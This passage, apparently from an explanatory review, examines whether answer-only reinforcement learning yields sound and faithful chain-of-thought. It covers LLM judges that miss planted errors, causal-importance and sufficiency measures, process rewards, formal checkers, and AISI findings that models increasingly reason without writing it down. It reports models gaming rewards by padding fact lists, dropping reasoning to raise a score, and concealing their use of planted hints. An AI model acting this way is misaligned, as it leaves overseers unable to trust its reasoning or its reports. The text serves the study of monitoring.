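| Sound | 40% | 90% | +0.54 |
| Muddled | 40% | 20% | −0.92 |
| Shortcut | 20% | 100% | +0.75 |

The assumption holds in this example, because flawed reasoning as a whole is right only 47% of the time. Training still reinforces the shortcut more than it reinforces sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce bad reasoning when their assumption fails. This example shows that it can also do so when the assumption holds.

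*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines science benchmarks, raises the possibility of a similar process. A model that guesses an answer and then checks it gets the same reward as one that derives it, and more than one that gives up. The paper presents this as a conjecture and proposes a controlled training experiment to test it.

Researchers also disagree about how often right answers rest on bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues found many such cases when they read the untrained model's solutions. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers in a random sample checked by hand. Yue and colleagues also read solutions to hard grade-school problems and found a sound one for nearly every problem the untrained model had solved. Competition problems may leave more room for lucky answers.

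### Whether the judge reads the steps

CoT-Pass@K relies on a model to judge the reasoning, because there are tens of thousands of competition solutions, too many for people to read. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ran it several times on each solution, and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested that judge and two larger ones by damaging good solutions on purpose. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made several altered copies of each. The table gives the share that each judge accepted:

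| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning led to a drop of only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but they accepted more of them when the same wrong number also appeared in the steps. A judge that checked the mathematics would have accepted fewer of these, since they contain more errors.

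Taşaltı and colleagues point out that a lenient reader might forgive a single changed number as a slip. The second row may therefore overstate the problem, but the result in the last row is harder to excuse.

The measure also adds little for newer models. With 64 tries, CoT-Pass@K was on average 19.7 points below ordinary coverage for models from the Qwen2.5 generation, but only 4.1 points below for newer ones. The judge approved 62% of the older models' right answers and 95% of the newer models'. The comparison doesn't show whether the newer models reason better or just write in a way that judges accept more readily. The newer models it covers have at most 9 billion parameters.

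The gap Wen and colleagues report may still be real, because a judge that misses one wrong number can still detect a solution that makes no sense. But given the audit, a judge's approval of a solution can't be taken as verification of its reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend publishing a judge's response to planted errors alongside its results. The shop's test with damaged replies would also work here, if one date or amount in the reasoning were changed.

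### Measuring use and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford University define a measure for each of the other two properties.

Causal importance measures whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning short, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it gives to its original answer. They repeat this for every possible cut and compare each probability with the one after the full reasoning:

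importance = average over all cuts of JS(probability after the cut, probability after the full reasoning)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 when they are equal and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms.

Suppose the refund agent's reasoning has ten parts, and by the end the agent gives "refund £38" a probability of 90%. If the probability was already 90% after the first part, the importance is 0. If it stayed at 10% until the eighth part, seven cuts each contribute 0.53, and the average over all ten cuts is 0.37.

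But if the probability jumps at the second part, the importance is only 0.05, even though the answer depends just as much on the reasoning. A model can therefore also score low because it works out the answer early and spends the rest of its reasoning checking it.

To measure sufficiency, the researchers delete the stated answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning can point clearly to an answer and still skip steps or contain mistakes, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

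### What training did on 40 tasks

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks, with a reward based only on the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short barely changed the answer on those tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

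Scores rarely recovered on tasks where they started low. In an extreme case, a small Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions, instead of reasoning.

The researchers then trained copies of the Qwen model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about five points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were 18 points ahead. Low scores mostly marked puzzles where reasoning was unnecessary, and letting it decay there during training did not reduce accuracy. The decay does matter to anyone who reads a trace to find out why an agent acted, because the written reasoning on those puzzles has little to do with the answer.

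Results were better on harder problems. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. That is a 45-point gain in accuracy, so 50 points is not a sharp threshold.

The study's measures can miss errors in reasoning, as in the solution it prints from this experiment. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. This region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5, and answered 4.5. This solution passes a check of the answer, and a reader who follows its steps gets the same number, even though it describes the wrong shape.

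### Two remedies and a complication

The Stanford researchers first tried supervised training before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and gave the model worked reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini. The scores after reinforcement learning were approximately:

| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
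| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose with the larger sets, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. Staff who know the policy would need a few days to write 64 worked examples for the refund agent.

The alternative, which needs no worked examples, is to add either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, alongside the score for the answer. When the researchers did this, rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as when they rewarded only the answer. A model could cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the traces with any restatement of the question removed, and the gains remained.

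Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found a problem with the importance reward. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They also planted hints in some questions, such as a professor's supposed answer, and counted how often the model admitted using a hint that had changed its answer:

| Added to the reward for a right answer | Accuracy on new puzzles | Admits using the hint |
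|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Causal importance | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Sufficiency | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Dependence on the order of steps | 46.8% | 34.0% |

With the importance reward, the reasoning averaged 316 tokens, down from 1,890 with the answer reward alone, and only 30% of the solutions derived their answer explicitly. According to the researchers, this happens because a model can raise its importance score by leaving out useful reasoning. Its answer is then closer to a guess, which changes easily when part of the text is missing.

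The importance reward lowered accuracy by only two points on the two kinds of puzzle used for training, which is close to the Stanford result. Accuracy fell more on unfamiliar puzzles.

CRoS, the method in the last row, shuffles the steps instead of deleting them. It then measures how much the shuffling lowers the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the answer. Shuffling keeps the information in each step, so the model gains nothing by leaving information out. But some good reasoning doesn't depend on order. The refund agent can check the damage, the delivery date and the price in any order, so CRoS would give that reasoning a low score even if every check mattered.

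The improvement from CRoS is also less certain than the loss from the importance reward. On 500 problems, CRoS's 5-point lead over answer-only training is about 1.6 standard errors, while the loss from the importance reward is about 2.5. Yu, Chen and colleagues also report better reasoning, but they measured it with CoT-Pass@K and the same 8-billion-parameter judge that accepted 92% of solutions with a wrong number in the middle. The trained model also followed planted hints more often and was less likely to decline questions that have no answer.

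### Rewarding longer reasoning

A cruder reward pays for the amount of reasoning. Vo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on logic and physics questions for students, with a reward that combined five scores. Exact answers had a weight of 50% and "reasoning depth" a weight of 10%. The results on 438 held-out questions were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
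|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 56.62% | 55.94% |
| Correct premises (logic) or units (physics) | 77.70% | 75.33% |
| Reasoning depth | 50.68% | 72.20% |
| Valid output format | 98.17% | 94.52% |

Depth is the number of written steps divided by four, capped at 1, so the increase means the model wrote about three counted steps instead of two. A false step counts as much as a true one. Vo and colleagues describe depth as a proxy, not proof that the logic is valid.

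The fall in accuracy amounts to three questions and could easily be due to chance. The answers also passed through a physics solver that could overrule the model. Without the solver, accuracy fell from 51.14% to 50.23%.

A weight of 10% was enough to produce this change because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward between otherwise equal answers, so those differences decide what the model learns from them. If the model gives three equally right answers with two, two and four steps, the four-step answer's reward is only 0.05 higher, but its advantage is +1.41, the same as a right answer would get if the other two were wrong.

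### When a step-checker becomes the reward

A more ambitious approach scores each step with a process reward model, which is trained to estimate whether a step is correct given the question and the earlier steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that this can work very well in mathematics, but warns that rewarding plausible steps can teach a model to sound right while becoming less reliable.

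The formula for combining the scores can reward a model for skipping steps, even if the checker is accurate. In the textbook's version, each step's score is the logarithm of its estimated chance of being correct, so no step scores above zero. If training adds these scores, four steps that are each 90% likely to be correct total −0.42, while a single such step scores −0.11.

*VeriGate* (2026) gives an example of the failure that the textbook warns about. A model trained on a process reward model's step scores wrote a neat step-by-step solution that scored highly, although it contained a basic error and ended in a wrong answer. The paper's method uses step scores only when the answer check provides no training signal, such as when every answer in a group is wrong. This limits how far mistaken step scores can mislead the model, and models trained this way were less prone to the problem.

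Step-checkers also go out of date. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) points out that a fixed checker often can't keep up as training changes how a model reasons, and that collecting step labels for a new one takes a lot of work.

Some methods avoid a learned checker by building the reward from existing solutions. Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, hid formulas and steps in worked solutions and rewarded a model for restoring them, or shuffled the steps and rewarded it for recovering the order. They then trained the model on final answers in the usual way. One-try accuracy averaged 9.86% higher in relative terms than with ordinary training, which would raise a score of 30% to about 33%. The reported gains are in the accuracy of final answers, and a model that repairs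 other people's solutions well may still make mistakes in its own.

A reward can go wrong even when the checker makes no errors. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a model had to name the facts behind an access policy's decisions. One of the flawed checkers rewarded it for listing enough facts to determine the decision, and the model learned to pad its list with irrelevant ones. The padding didn't show up in the overall accuracy score. Similarly, a refund agent that cites every field in the order record will always cite the delivery date, whether or not it understands why the date matters.

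Arunkumar and colleagues saw the same padding with an error-free checker when their reward favored a sufficient list over an exact one. They conclude that the reward criterion was at fault.

### Proofs that software can check

Formal logic offers the strictest check of individual steps. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical proofs, and its checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, however plausible that step looks. The proof is also the result, so there is no separate answer that might not depend on the reasoning.

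Vo and colleagues used a related tool, Z3, for their logic questions. To test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, Z3 searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is none, the conclusion follows. In the kettle case, the premises would be that the shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days, that the kettle was damaged and that it arrived 12 days ago. There is no situation in which all three are true and the customer is owed nothing, so a refund is due.

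These tools check a formal version of the problem, which a person or a model has to translate from the original. If a model wrongly writes the refund limit as 40 days, Z3 will confirm that a refund on day 35 is allowed, with no error in its logic. A team that uses Lean as a reward should write the statement to be proved and forbid the model from adding assumptions, or the model may earn the reward by proving something easier.

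Few of an agent's decisions have a full formal version. The 30-day rule does, but whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle does not.

### Reasoning that is not written down

All tests of written reasoning become less informative if the model can do the work without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this ability with mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes.

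AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several properties whose weakening makes models harder to oversee. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

The trend will probably continue, because it seems to come partly from ordinary improvements to models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without written steps when initial training improves their text prediction, and also after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving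 out specified content when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

For such models, low causal importance no longer suggests a guess or a shortcut, because the model may have worked the problem out carefully without writing anything. CoT-Pass@K would grade an explanation the model may not have needed. Sufficiency still measures whether a reader can follow the text, but not whether the text describes how the model decided. Counting the days since a delivery is far easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a strong refund agent could make most of its decisions without relying on written reasoning.

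However well an agent reasons silently, it can't know a delivery date it hasn't looked up, so its tool calls are useful evidence even when its written reasoning isn't. The shop can also test the decision by making the look-up tool return a delivery date 40 days ago instead of 12 days ago. If the agent still refunds the kettle, it isn't applying the 30-day limit, whatever it writes about the date.
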